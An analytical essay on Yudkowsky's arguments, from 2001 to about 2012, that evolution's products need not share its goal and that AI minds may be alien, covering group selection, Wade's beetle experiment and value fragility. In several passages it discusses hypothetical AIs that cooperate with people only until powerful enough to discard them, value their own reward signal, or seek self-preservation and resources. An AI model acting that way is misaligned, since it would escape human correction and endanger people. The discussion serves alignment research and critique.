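A machine could reach 67 by storing that number and subtracting its current number to find how much to add. It could also use a list of unrelated reflexes, which its ancestors acquired one at a time because reaching 67 helped them reproduce: add 4 to 63, add 5 to 62, add 7 to 60, and so on. The two designs behave identically until they encounter 61. The subtracting machine adds 6, but the other has no well-adapted reflex for 61, so it may add 8 and reach 69, which would surprise anyone who thought it was maximising fitness. If the environment changes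 so that 68 becomes the best number, the subtracting machine needs only one change, while the reflexes have to change one by one over many generations. Selection can still produce the reflexes, even though subtraction would be the better mechanism, because it has no foresight.

Humans are machines of the second kind with respect to their genes. Yudkowsky told the story to show how goal-directed behaviour can arise without anyone having a goal in mind. In 2001 he found the gap between what selection favours and what people want rather cheering. Evolution's motives are "horrifyingly pragmatic", he wrote, but they appear nowhere in human thinking, so people can be true and honest friends. Selection probably favoured loyalty that lasts beyond its immediate usefulness, because fair-weather friends drop allies they later need, and because people prefer loyal allies and are fairly good at spotting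 them.

### Punching an AI in the nose

Yudkowsky's main example in the chapter on anthropomorphism (the habit of expecting human traits in things that aren't human) is retaliation. Someone who gets punched tends to punch back without thinking. He suggested that a very young AI might only conclude that it should avoid standing in that spot next time. A more experienced one would realise that the fist was aimed at it and would follow it if it moved. It might then ask the attacker whether the punch was necessary.

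To invent retaliation unaided, the AI would also have to understand that the attacker wanted to damage it as an individual, rather than its memory chips or the city's traffic. It would need the idea of an opponent, perhaps borrowed from chess. And it would need to know that hitting back makes people less likely to hit it again, which depends on a fact about human psychology. People have all this built in because their ancestors benefited from it.

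The general premise is that an instinct like this is a complex adaptation, with many parts that selection fitted together over a very long time, and that such an adaptation doesn't appear in source code by itself. Yudkowsky compared the idea that it would to pizza growing on palm trees.

Yudkowsky reported having the same argument repeatedly. The other person would grant that an AI starts without an instinct to retaliate, then say that the AI will install one because retaliation is useful. Yudkowsky answered that the instinct would barely speed up an AI's response. Neurons fire about 200 times a second, so a person in a fight has no time to reason from first principles, and in any case the instinct evolved long before general reasoning did. An AI with 32 processors, each running at two billion steps a second, could almost instantly retrace reasoning it had already worked out. Making retaliation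 automatic might speed up its response by 1%, or by 0.01%, but the AI would then sometimes retaliate when doing so harmed its existing goals, so by those goals the change would be a bad trade.

This is a good answer to the claim that useful behaviour must become a permanent desire, but an AI could still behave that way without the desire. Yudkowsky imagined a traffic-control AI that needs 512 gigabytes of memory, and a vandal who hates machines and removes one of those gigabytes. The AI feels no insult, but it has a reason to get the memory back and stop the vandal from returning, since it can't manage traffic properly otherwise. Yudkowsky saw that some behaviour would be useful whatever an AI wanted. He wrote that even an AI that wanted to build a 200-foot cheesecake or exterminate humanity would find it worthwhile to cooperate with people as long as they could help or hurt it.

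### Selfishness, rebellion and AIs that read

Yudkowsky treated selfishness the same way, and gave it more weight. Selection acts mainly on individuals, so human desires centre on the individual who has them, but he thought minds in general need not work this way. A person who renounces selfishness has to suppress it and may relapse, whereas an AI without it has nothing to suppress. Such an AI might regard its own hardware much as he regarded his computer, as very useful but not important for its own sake. He called this perhaps the most fundamental difference between a human and a Friendly AI. The philosophy paper *The Selfish Machine* applies similar reasoning to extraterrestrials. They too would be products of natural selection, and altruism evolves only under specific conditions, so they might well share humanity's selfishness and appetite for power.

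Yudkowsky also explained human self-deception by evolution. He pictured four equally able people who want to become chief of a tribe. The first openly wants the perks. The second wants to help and expects to do about as well as anyone else. The third also wants to help and sincerely, but wrongly, expects to do much better. The fourth wants the perks and lies about it. The third gathers the most supporters, because people are good at detecting lies and he can make splendid promises without lying. Over many generations, this favours people who sincerely overrate themselves. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with no such history would be as likely to overrate a tadpole in a puddle as itself, though he conceded that a malfunction would more often affect something inside the AI than a tadpole.

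He dismissed rebellion too. People resent low status and dream of replacing the chief because, for their ancestors, tribal politics helped decide who got food and mates. An AI might still try to exterminate humanity, Yudkowsky wrote, but it would not make speeches about how humans had had their time. (Moravec had more or less made that speech on the machines' behalf.)

Some people objected that only evolution could produce AI, so AI would have evolved instincts after all. Yudkowsky doubted that evolution was the fastest route, and replied that selection produces selfishness only under particular conditions. He thought that if engineers scored each candidate separately on reasoning tests, and its original goals did not survive, the most likely result was an AI whose overriding goal was to solve whatever problem they gave it. That seems right as biology, but it should not have been reassuring,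 because a very powerful machine that cared only about its test problems would be extremely dangerous. He did accept that letting whole societies of AIs evolve together would make Friendliness substantially harder.

The argument has a more serious gap, which appears in one of Yudkowsky's footnotes. He allowed that a fairly stupid AI might pick up the idea of punching back from human literature, but said it might equally try to strangle the attacker, or burst into tears and accuse the attacker of not loving it any more. He treated this as a side issue. Language models, however, learn mostly from human writing, so developers can now give an AI humanlike reactions without evolving them or meaning to. An AI still won't be vengeful unless someone builds it that way, but someone may do so just by choosing the training text.

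### What the reassurance left out

Yudkowsky thought AI could be dangerous, but he wrote that Hollywood had trained people to worry about exactly the wrong things. He named several dangers that worried him more. An AI traffic controller with no wider goals might start running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving, because it had never considered that this was bad. An AI built to value only itself would be selfish the way a bacterium is, without the limits that other instincts place on human selfishness. He also discussed an AI that comes to value its own internal signal of success over success itself, though he expected a well-designed system to recognise this as a fault.

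Another problem was that an AI has practical reasons to cooperate with its approximate equals only until it is powerful enough to do without them. For its kindness to last beyond that point, the programmers would have to build it in deliberately. Yudkowsky thought this point might come very quickly, and that planners should assume they would get no second chance.

All of these dangers follow from the same premise as the reassurance. If complicated motives never appear in code by themselves, an AI will start without resentment, but also without mercy or common sense. How reassuring that is depends on how easily engineers can add the mercy and common sense. In 2001 Yudkowsky was fairly hopeful. He mentioned the worry that an AI told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might convert the whole Solar System into computing material and kill everyone in the process.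 He answered that an AI that fully understood human judgments about what is friendly might not need clumsy safeguards, and he expected an AI that wanted to be Friendly to help correct its programmers' mistakes. The hard part is getting an AI to want to be Friendly, and the evolutionary argument helps with that only by showing that no selfish instinct will be in the way.

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky (2002) drafted the following spring, is mainly a theory of how intelligence works. It adopts Tooby and Cosmides's view of the mind as a collection of mechanisms that evolved for particular jobs. The version later published in a collection (Yudkowsky, 2007) includes a section on advantages that other kinds of mind could have over evolved ones, especially in improving themselves. His example in 2001 was that an AI could redesign itself in ways that require many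 simultaneous changes, which evolution can't do. On this view, human minds are a poor guide to what a mind can do, as well as to what it will want.

### Ten genes and the map of possible minds

Yudkowsky returned to these ideas in a much darker tone in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky 2006). He wrote it as a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection from Oxford University Press that came out in 2008 (Yudkowsky 2008). When he announced the draft, he called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect their links from the 2001 text.

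The chapter begins its biology with a calculation. Suppose an adaptation needs ten genes, and half the members of a species carry each one, independently of the others. The chance that a given animal has the full set is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

The other 1,023 lack at least one of the genes, so the adaptation doesn't work in them. Sexual reproduction also reshuffles genes in every generation, so even the young of the animal with all ten will usually lack some, and selection has almost nothing to act on. Complex adaptations therefore have to spread one gene at a time. Gene A must be useful alone and become common before gene B, which depends on A, gives any reliable advantage. By the time all ten genes have each reached 99% of the population, about 90% of animals have the whole adaptation. Animals of the same species therefore tend to differ in simple traits but share complex ones, as robins differ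 in the smoothness of their feathers but share wings.

The figure of 1 in 1,024 assumes that the genes are independent. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, which can raise the odds a lot. A species can also have two complex forms, such as males and females. These complications affect the number more than the conclusion that members of a species share nearly all of their complex machinery.

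Yudkowsky concluded that in humans, that machinery includes the emotions. People in every known culture feel anger, fear and joy, and show them with the same facial expressions. They overlook how alike they are and expect any other intelligence to be like them, which worked well while every intelligence they met was human. He cited an experiment in which Justin Barrett and Frank Keil told people stories about an imaginary supercomputer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. When people retold the stories, they tended to describe the computer as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Other participants did this even more strongly with stories about God, although they professed to believe that God can be everywhere at once.

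He also recalled old science fiction magazines, whose covers showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. If someone objected that a giant insect would prefer other giant insects, the illustrator might reply that an advanced insect would discover how pleasant soft skin is and re-engineer itself to like it. But an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change. People who expected an AI to give itself a retaliation instinct made the same mistake.

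The ten-gene argument shows that human minds are similar to each other, but not how different other minds could be. To argue that they could be very different, Yudkowsky relied partly on evolution's tendency to keep old designs. Many of the genes that lay out the body are the same in humans and fruit flies, and the molecular machinery that cells use to make their fuel has hardly changed in two billion years. An engineer doesn't have to keep any of it. Yudkowsky therefore asked readers to picture a map of possible minds with all humans in one tiny circle, inside a slightly larger circle for all life on Earth, where two AIs might differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia.

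Yudkowsky placed natural selection outside the map of possible minds, in the larger space of optimisation processes that surrounds it. Nearly every way of arranging the matter in a robin produces something that can't fly, but selection found one that can, without a mind. He compared an optimisation process to a friend driving a visitor to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict a single turn but can predict where they will end up. The comparison fits selection imperfectly, because selection has no destination, but it shows that something can be very good at producing results without having any human feelings about them. Biologists before the 1960s often wrongly expected evolution to produce kind outcomes.

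### Building AI without understanding it

Yudkowsky argued that no one can predict what an arbitrary program will do, but that engineers don't need to, because they can choose designs they understand. They can build a bridge that will hold a 30-ton lorry without being able to tell, for every possible structure, whether it would hold one. Natural selection involves no such understanding and works by keeping accidental changes that succeed. Yudkowsky feared that researchers would produce AI in a similar way, by accumulating working algorithms without deeply understanding how the combined system worked, and would believe it was friendly only because they hoped so.

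He illustrated this with a story about the US Army, which he warned might be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network to tell photographs of woods with camouflaged tanks from photographs of empty woods. It correctly classified all 100 photographs they had held back for testing, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. Yudkowsky applied the lesson to a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted to train machines to recognise human happiness in faces and voices and to value it. Yudkowsky argued that such a machine might behave well while it was weak, and later fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that the comparison with the tank network does not apply to reinforcement learning (training by reward) in general.

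Yudkowsky also said the early belief that layered neural networks would turn out to be intelligent was like alchemy. That was a poor forecast, since much larger networks of this kind now power the leading AI systems. But he was right about how people would build AI, because nobody writes a network's billions of settings by hand or can say in detail what most of them do.

The chapter uses evolution as an example of a bad way to build something, because the builder understands nothing. It doesn't yet make the argument about goals that became central to Yudkowsky's essays from 2007 on.

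### From possible minds to actual ones

Whether the minds people build will be alien depends on how people choose designs, which can't be inferred from the size of the map. Most ways of bolting iron together don't make an engine, yet car factories produce working engines all day. Suppose there were a million possible designs for a mind and only ten were humanlike. A random draw would pick a humanlike one once in 100,000 tries on average. But if engineers start from one of those ten nine times out of ten, and stay close to it, most of the minds they build will be humanlike.

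Yudkowsky partly anticipated this. He told readers not to generalise about all possible minds, and said their task was to choose one particular optimisation process that they could justifiably expect to have good effects. Read strictly, the map supports only the modest claim that you can infer very little about what something will do from knowing that it is intelligent. I think that claim is the part of the chapter that holds up best, but it doesn't establish how probable disaster is.

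The philosopher Colin Allen raised the question of how people choose in a reply printed with *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a book chapter that reused part of Yudkowsky's text. Allen pointed out that engineers, like evolution, modify inherited designs, starting with an existing platform and repeatedly testing and refining it. The risks might therefore be quite different if superhuman AI grew out of self-driving cars than if it grew out of military robots, and Allen complained that Yudkowsky had jumped straight to the superhuman machine. This criticism is fair, and it greatly narrows the range of possible minds that matters. It doesn't show that the remaining minds are humanlike, since an inherited platform can be as strange as a new one.

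The warning about building without understanding comes closer to supplying the missing premise. If developers keep whatever passes their tests, the tests constrain only the traits they measure. Many different designs may pass, as both adding machines do until a 61 comes up, and these designs can differ in everything else. So there is reason to expect surprises in untested traits, though experiments would have to show how many of the passing designs would behave badly. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online companion to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, likewise emphasizes training. It describes AI whose strange actions are a complex consequence of how it was trained, and which is more likely to be indifferent to people than to hate them.

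Training on human writing, by contrast, favours designs that can reproduce what people say and how they reason. The resulting systems are far more humanlike in conversation than a randomly chosen design would be. This training is weaker evidence about their motives, since a system can predict what an angry or a generous person would write without being either.

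## Yudkowsky's essays on why evolution's products do not share its goal, 2007 to 2009

In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky used evolution as an example of building something without understanding it. A year later he asked what goals such a process gives the minds it produces. He was writing almost daily on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with Robin Hanson, and he spent much of November 2007 on natural selection. Those essays argue that evolution's products do not share its goal, in nearly the form people still use, though they hardly mention AI. One reader complained in the comments that Yudkowsky kept saying evolution was stupid and slow when many people wanted to hear about AI.

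### The argument in seven steps

Yudkowsky did not set the argument out as a list. Put together from the essays, it goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection spreads genes according to how many copies they leave, and nothing else counts.
2. Selection responds only to results that have already happened, so it can't plan.
3. Early brains could not work out what would help them reproduce months later. Selection therefore left animals with desires for things close at hand, such as sweet food, that had usually gone along with reproducing.
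4. When human ancestors began to reason about distant consequences, they used the ability to get what they already wanted.
5. Those desires persist when the environment changes, even if satisfying them no longer leads to more offspring.
6. So people want many things other than inclusive genetic fitness, although selection favoured nothing else.
7. An AI that people produce by optimising for some target may likewise end up wanting something other than the target.

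Steps 1 to 5 are claims about biology, and step 6 follows from them. Step 7 is an inference by analogy, which Yudkowsky does little to defend in the 2007 essays.

The view of selection in the first two steps comes from the earliest of these essays. *An Alien God* begins with the apparent purpose in nature. A rabbit's legs seem made for running and a fox's jaws for tearing, but it would be odd for one designer to want both. On Yudkowsky's account there are as many evolutions as species, and none of them is directed at making nature pleasant. *Evolution as alien god*, a summary on LessWrong (the discussion site that grew out of the blog), adds that people who know evolution has no mind still tend to picture a helpful spirit that improves species.

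One commenter objected that inclusive fitness is not, strictly speaking, anyone's goal, because genes and selection have no minds. This is correct but does little to weaken Yudkowsky's argument, which needs only a difference between what made genes spread and what people want.

### Why people have no built-in desire for fitness

Yudkowsky explains the biology most fully in *Thou Art Godshatter*, which the website Read the Sequences reprints. The title borrows a word from Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where godshatter is what a superintelligence leaves behind when it forces its knowledge into a human brain.

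Yudkowsky starts by asking why people care about anything besides spreading their genes, if that is all selection favoured. The most direct design would seem to be a person who cared about nothing else. Such people would have sex only to reproduce, and would stop eating sweets as soon as sweets harmed them. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she was sick enough to be a net drain on the family, then kill herself.

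He thought a creature like this was possible in principle. When people objected, as they sometimes did, that an animal without a separate drive to eat would starve, he replied that it would eat if it wanted to reproduce and knew that starving would prevent it. He also said that an animal that knew how often aimless exploration had helped its ancestors would explore without needing to enjoy it. He therefore had to explain why selection never produced such an animal.

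One reason evolution did not give humans the goal of maximising fitness is that they knew too little to pursue it. Yudkowsky wrote that no human being had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. The concept alone would have been little use, because someone trying to maximise fitness would also need to know when it helps to return favours, or to put on a display too demanding for a weaker rival to match. Biologists worked out much of this only in the past fifty years or so.

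Selection might have built in the knowledge, as it built in the desire to eat. On this point, Yudkowsky distinguished planning from learning from results. An animal that eats sugary food in autumn stores fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. No animal before humans could follow this chain. But ancestors who liked apples left more descendants than those who didn't, so liking apples spread, and each animal only had to learn where the apples were. The rewards selection built in are closely tied to what the animal does today but only loosely to how many young it has next year.

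Human ancestors therefore already had many desires when they became able to plan. Using the new ability to satisfy those desires was, in Yudkowsky's words, "a relatively simple hack". Replacing them with a single desire for fitness would have meant rebuilding the whole system of motives at once. Selection can't do that, because every intermediate version has to out-reproduce its neighbours, and an ancestor with a vague wish for descendants but no appetite would have reproduced less than one who liked fruit.

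Selection is also slow. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky used a standard approximation from population genetics for the average time a helpful gene takes to spread through a population of *N*, if it raises its carrier's reproduction by a fraction *s* and doesn't die out by chance first:

generations ≈ 2 ln(*N*) ÷ *s*.

For a gene with a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000, this gives 2 × 11.5 ÷ 0.03, or about 768 generations, which is about 19,000 years at 25 years per generation. A new copy of such a gene also has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the population. A new system of motives would need many genes, so it is not surprising that selection hasn't rebuilt human desires around a concept that biologists formulated a few decades ago.

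This explanation is persuasive, but Yudkowsky argued for it from plausibility, and nobody has measured how much harder it would be to evolve one long-range planner than a thousand short-range desires. Selection also gave people desires closer to a desire for fitness than the essay's examples suggest. Most people love their children, and another commenter pointed out that sperm banks exist because some people will go to great lengths to have a child. Wanting children is still different from wanting fitness, since few men who want a family are eager to father hundreds of children they will never meet.

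### Sugar and contraception

Yudkowsky's standard examples show what happens to a desire when its surroundings change. In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, he used the human sense of taste. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce and valuable, so people who craved them ate better and raised more children. The craving has hardly changed, but shops now sell as much sugar and fat as anyone can eat, and someone who follows the craving may become ill. The person doesn't experience the craving as a malfunction, and learning why ice cream tastes good does not make it taste worse.

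Contraception separates the desire from the result more completely. Imagine two kinds of ancestor. One wants sex, and the other wants descendants and has sex in order to get them. Without contraception, both might have six children. Selection responds to the number of children, so it can't favour one motive over the other while the numbers are equal, and the desire for sex is far easier to build. Now give both of them reliable contraception. The one who wants descendants still has six children, while the other may have one, or none. The difference in motives was there all along, but nothing in the old environment brought it out. (The reflexes of Yudkowsky's 2001 adding machine fail at 61 for the same reason.)

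In a comment on *Thou Art Godshatter*, one reader argued that people feel no revulsion towards condoms because humans have so much sex. If men and women met only once a year, on a beach, and a woman who didn't become pregnant had to wait until the next year, the reader wrote, people would hate anything that wasted the opportunity. The reader added that people also use sex for social signalling, so a man who announced that he would have sex only to cause a pregnancy might put some women off. Someone replied that selection would have produced the revulsion only if contraception had existed at the time.

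The reply seems right, but the objection improves the example. Selection can make people very particular about choices their ancestors often faced. Their motives diverge from evolution's goal when a new environment offers a choice that hardly ever came up before. On this reading, contraception is better evidence of what happens outside the conditions in which selection shaped human motives than of how badly it shaped them overall.

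### Could selection still catch up?

James Miller asked whether descendants who do maximise their genetic fitness would eventually dominate the galaxy. Over time, any population that prefers music to reproduction will lose ground to one that doesn't. A respondent in the thread conceded that this was a problem and linked to an essay by Nick Bostrom.

Another reader gave a present-day case, the Laestadians, a Christian revival movement in which families of ten children are common. Ten children per couple multiplies a group by five each generation, or 625 times in four generations, if all of them stay and do the same. Four out of five would have to leave in every generation to keep the group the same size. Selection here favors belonging to a community that values large families, rather than a desire for inclusive fitness, and it works partly through culture. The case still shows that the gap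 contraception opened need not last.

A commenter using the name Unknown took this further, arguing that evolution has produced creatures that can consciously pursue goals and has given many of them some desire to raise children. Selection only has to strengthen that desire, Unknown argued, and in time it may produce people who care about nothing else. Unknown wondered what would be wrong with that, since such people would find human tastes as ridiculous as humans find theirs. The replies were rather weak. One reader said the human point of view had the advantage because humans exist and these descendants don't.

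Yudkowsky had already granted the biological point, writing that a billion more years of selection might well produce true fitness-maximisers if intelligent creatures were foolish enough to let selection continue. This proviso matters for AI because someone who keeps optimising a system under new conditions can close gaps that the old conditions left open, but only while the system can't stop the process. Humans may soon be able to choose their descendants' genes, and they are unlikely to use that power to make those descendants care only about fitness.

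### Foxes that were meant to breed less

Yudkowsky also used biology to show how people mispredict what an optimisation process will produce. Until the mid-1960s, some serious biologists expected predators to limit their own breeding. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, he named Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee and J. L. Brereton among them. He used foxes and rabbits as the example, and admitted that he had forgotten which species the dispute actually involved.

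If foxes breed without limit, they eat all the rabbits and starve. But if the foxes live in separate groups, the groups that breed less avoid starvation, their young move into the territory of groups that died out, and genes for restraint spread. Similar reasoning appeared in anthropology. In *On The False Allure of Group Selection*, Tooby says that Marvin Harris once argued that warfare and male supremacy were a form of population control.

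The difficulty is that foxes who hold back don't get to keep the rabbits they spare. Their greedier neighbours have more cubs, and those cubs eat the rabbits. Restraint can spread only if its benefits go mostly to other foxes that carry the genes for it. The condition is

*C*/*B* < *F*ₛₜ,

which is Hamilton's rule rearranged, with *F*ₛₜ, the average relatedness between a fox and a randomly chosen neighbour who benefits, in place of *r*. If a fox gives up one cub and the food it saves lets its neighbours raise two more, *C*/*B* is one-half, and the neighbours would have to be more closely related to it than full siblings are.

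Yudkowsky described a simulation with conditions more favorable to restraint. Altruism reduced an animal's fitness by 3%, groups made up entirely of altruists were twice as fit as entirely selfish ones, each group had 25 members, and migrants from other groups replaced a fifth of the animals that died. Altruists and selfish animals coexisted under these conditions. When the groups grew to 50, or the fitness loss rose to 6%, the altruists disappeared. When the loss exceeded 10%, group selection worked only in groups of about five. Foxes giving up cubs do not seem to fit these conditions well. In the wild, predators did not show restraint, and their populations kept crashing.

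The wider debate about group selection continues. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists conditions that favour it, such as small groups of close relatives with few migrants, and reports that most biologists think those conditions are too rare to explain how cooperation evolved. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a revised version of group selection had returned and that biologists have to include population structure in their calculations, but he objected to how people had come to expect restraint.

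### What happened to the beetles

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence came from a laboratory experiment. In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, Wade (1976) applied selection to whole populations of red flour beetles every 37 days. In one treatment he favoured the populations with the most adults, and in another those with the fewest. He also kept control populations to see how ordinary selection among individual beetles affected the numbers. Selecting whole groups had a very large effect. After nine rounds, the populations selected for size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for smallness averaged 20, according to Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*.

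Yudkowsky wrote that adult beetles in the small populations "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae" rather than restrain their breeding. He thought this was obvious in retrospect, because eating other beetles' young keeps the group small without reducing the number of the eater's own offspring.

The evidence for this ending is weaker than Yudkowsky suggested. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith checked the paper Yudkowsky cited and described the results in *Deep atheism and AI risk*. In the cited paper's table, adults from the low-number populations ate eggs and larvae at a lower rate than the controls, and at about the same rate as adults from the high-number populations. Carlsmith found nothing about female larvae in particular, and wondered whether Yudkowsky had meant a different paper. However, Goldsby and colleagues report that cannibalism was higher where Wade had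 favoured small groups.

Part of the conflict may come from averaging. The small populations differed significantly from one another in five of the nine traits that Wade measured, so they may have stayed small in different ways, some by cannibalism and others not. The experiment shows that selection among groups can change their size enormously, but it doesn't clearly show that cannibalism kept the populations small, as in Yudkowsky's essay, and it certainly doesn't show that the beetles singled out females.

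The experiment also differed from the theory it was supposed to discredit in how groups were selected. Wynne-Edwards and the others expected groups to survive because they avoided famine, whereas Wade chose small populations himself, whether or not they were about to run out of food. A commenter called Wiseman argued that the result vindicated group selection, since a population that stays small spares its food supply no matter how it stays small. Another reader, bigjeff, replied that Yudkowsky was attacking the prediction of voluntary restraint, not group selection as such, which is a fair reading of both essays.

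### Predicting a process that is not like you

In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky (2008) returned to the beetles the following August. His main point was that people find good plans quickly because their brains hardly ever produce plans they would hate. He asked readers to imagine a tribe about to run short of food. Somebody will propose that each couple have only one child until the shortage ends. Nobody will propose that everyone have as many children as possible and then hunt down and eat each other's daughters, or that they all chew off their toes.

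This makes the brain efficient at choosing what to do but unreliable at guessing what a different process will do. Mutations for restraint and for eating the neighbours' young arise about equally easily, but the second kind spreads much faster. A biologist who asks what selection would do about overpopulation and accepts the first sensible answer that comes to mind has considered only the answers a decent person would give.

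Few people openly assume that an AI must reason as they do. Yudkowsky said that if you tell people an AI need not work the way they do, they will keep their conclusion and come up with a reason why any AI must reason like them. The biologists had done much the same when they argued that foxes that restrained their breeding would leave more descendants. They chose that conclusion because they wanted it to be true, and used group selection to support it afterwards.

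He explained the habit much as he had explained self-deception in his 2001 story about would-be chiefs, saying that it evolved because people argue best for what they honestly believe. Michael Vassar asked for evidence of this, because research on deception had found that most people detect lies at about chance level. But wishful thinking is common whatever its origin, so the main argument doesn't depend on this explanation.

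J Thomas raised the sharper objection that people short of resources have found the ugly solution many times, by enslaving their neighbours and preventing them from having children. He suggested that Yudkowsky had been too optimistic about human beings because he was a good man. Yudkowsky answered that he had never ruled out some human thinking of it. He had claimed only that it would not occur to his readers and had not occurred to the biologists. The exchange still narrows the lesson, because what people fail to imagine depends on who they are and how they live. Someone who had read more history might have predicted the beetles' behaviour better.

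Another commenter, Marcio Baraco, suspected Yudkowsky of predicting the theory's downfall after the fact. The suspicion is reasonable, because cannibalism is easy to call obvious once you have read that it happened. If the beetle populations had stayed small because the beetles laid fewer eggs, that would have looked obvious too. A better test is whether someone who thinks only about what a process rewards can say in advance what it will produce.

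An experiment with hens suggests that this way of thinking can also lead to a pleasant answer. The biologist David Sloan Wilson, a leading defender of group selection, describes it in *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, on the website ProSocial World. William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, bred caged hens for egg production in two ways. When he bred from the best layer in each cage, production fell. The best layers were bullies that out-laid their cage-mates by suppressing them, and after six generations the birds plucked and killed one another. When he bred from all the hens in the best cages, production rose by 160% in six generations and the hens were peaceful. Both methods used groups of sisters, so kinship alone doesn't explain the difference.

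So selection need not produce something ugly, and a person who always expects the ugliest outcome will sometimes be as wrong as Wynne-Edwards was. The criteria Muir used to choose hens explain both his bullies and his peaceful hens. Much later, a commenter on *Anthropomorphic Optimism* asked what would have happened if Wade had also rejected populations that ate their young. Nobody answered, but Muir's success with the second rule suggests that it might have worked.

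### Three conclusions about human values

Yudkowsky's readers tend to take three ideas from these essays together: that human values are complex, that they are accidents of history, and that an AI will not acquire them by default. The biology supports some of these ideas much more strongly than others.

Of Yudkowsky's claims about human values, evolutionary biology best supports the claim that they are complex. If selection gave human ancestors a separate reward for each of many things that helped them reproduce, people should want many things, and they do. Yudkowsky's list includes sugar, sex, status, music, children and learning for its own sake, and he called the result "a thousand shards of desire". The biology doesn't show how hard it would be to pass these desires on to a machine. They would be hard to list from memory, but a machine might be able to learn them from enough examples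 without anyone writing out the list.

Human values are accidents in the sense that a different past would have produced different desires. In *Three Worlds Collide*, a story Yudkowsky published in 2009, humans meet an alien species that eats its own children and whose word for "good" means eating them. The story illustrates the claim but isn't evidence for it. Some human values may not be very accidental. Moravec pointed out that problem solving evolved separately in crows and octopuses. Parental care has also evolved many times, presumably because helpless young die without it, so other intelligent species that raise their young might have a good deal in common with people. This gives little reason to expect the same of AI, which has no ancestors that raised young.

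Yudkowsky argued for the conclusion about AI most directly in *Value is Fragile*, in January 2009. Carlsmith quotes its thesis that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by something that has inherited human morals reliably and in detail. Yudkowsky used boredom to show how a mind could have nearly all human values and still produce a nearly worthless future. A mind that lacked only our dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time.

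Biology doesn't establish this. The argument also requires that developers fail to pass on some important value, that nobody notices and corrects the omission, and that the AI is powerful enough to shape the whole future by itself and pushes its goals to the extreme. A person who never got bored would probably not ruin the world, because people have limited power and many other people to deal with.

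Yudkowsky's explanation of why people don't desire fitness raises another problem for going from evolution to AI, because it is largely a list of things that selection can't do. *Thou Art Godshatter* gives as the main reason that "evolution is stupid in an absolute sense". Yudkowsky says that a human engineer who had invented a creature that can reason would have replaced all the old rewards with a plain statement of what they were for. This strengthens the objection that engineers are unlike evolution, since developers who can redesign a system might avoid any gap between its goals and theirs.

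To apply this conclusion to AI, one has to assume that developers are in practice more like selection than like this engineer. This would mean that they cannot write a goal directly into the system, and can only keep whatever scores well and hope that it has the right motives. Yudkowsky had warned in 2006 that researchers might build AI in roughly this way. He couldn't know from biology alone whether they would, because that depended on how people chose to work. Years later, the main point in dispute became whether his warning describes the training of neural networks.

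Some readers hoped that an AI would arrive at good values simply by being intelligent. Roko, commenting on *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, suggested that if the structure of the universe contains objective values, a significant fraction of possible minds will come close to them. His candidates were four drives that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro expected in almost any goal-seeking system: self-preservation, acquiring resources, efficiency and creativity. Roko thought these were the best aspects of human civilisation. Larry D'Anna replied that someone who discovered an objective value commanding them to torture kittens would surely ignore it.

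Yudkowsky answered that agents can want the same means without sharing an end. A machine that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to make cheesecakes will both try to survive and to collect all the resources they can. Each would prefer the other dead, and humans would prefer that neither existed. This is a good reply to the hope that shared drives would make machines friendly. It leaves open whether there are objective values of some other kind, a question for moral philosophy that human evolution does little to settle.

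In the same thread, Yudkowsky stated most clearly what he wanted people to do about the problem. Lara Foster wrote that the essay was terrifying, because if everyone is prone to this kind of optimism, nobody can be trusted to build a friendly AI. Yudkowsky replied that bridges stay up anyway because engineers calculate, and he wanted a mathematics of Friendly AI that would give similarly precise predictions. Until then, he said, people could throw out every vaguely optimistic argument about how friendly someone's design would be. Vaguely pessimistic arguments should meet the same standard, and the comparison with evolution doesn't yet meet it, because it describes one way goals can go wrong but gives no way to calculate how often they will.

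## The feasibility argument in premises, and the computing cost of repeating evolution, 2008 to 2012

The feasibility argument began to include numerical estimates while the goals argument still had none. Moravec had estimated how much computing power it takes to run a brain. Around 2010, a few philosophers and computer scientists set out his argument in premises and estimated how much computing power it would take to find a brain's design by repeating evolution. Their estimates were vastly larger than his.

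### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
3. So, unless something stops them, people will produce AI before long.

Chalmers used "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" to mean within centuries. A nuclear war might stop people from building AI, or they might lose interest or ban the research. His conclusion is therefore much weaker than Moravec's "in short order". Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. He distrusted forecasts based on hardware trends because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms.

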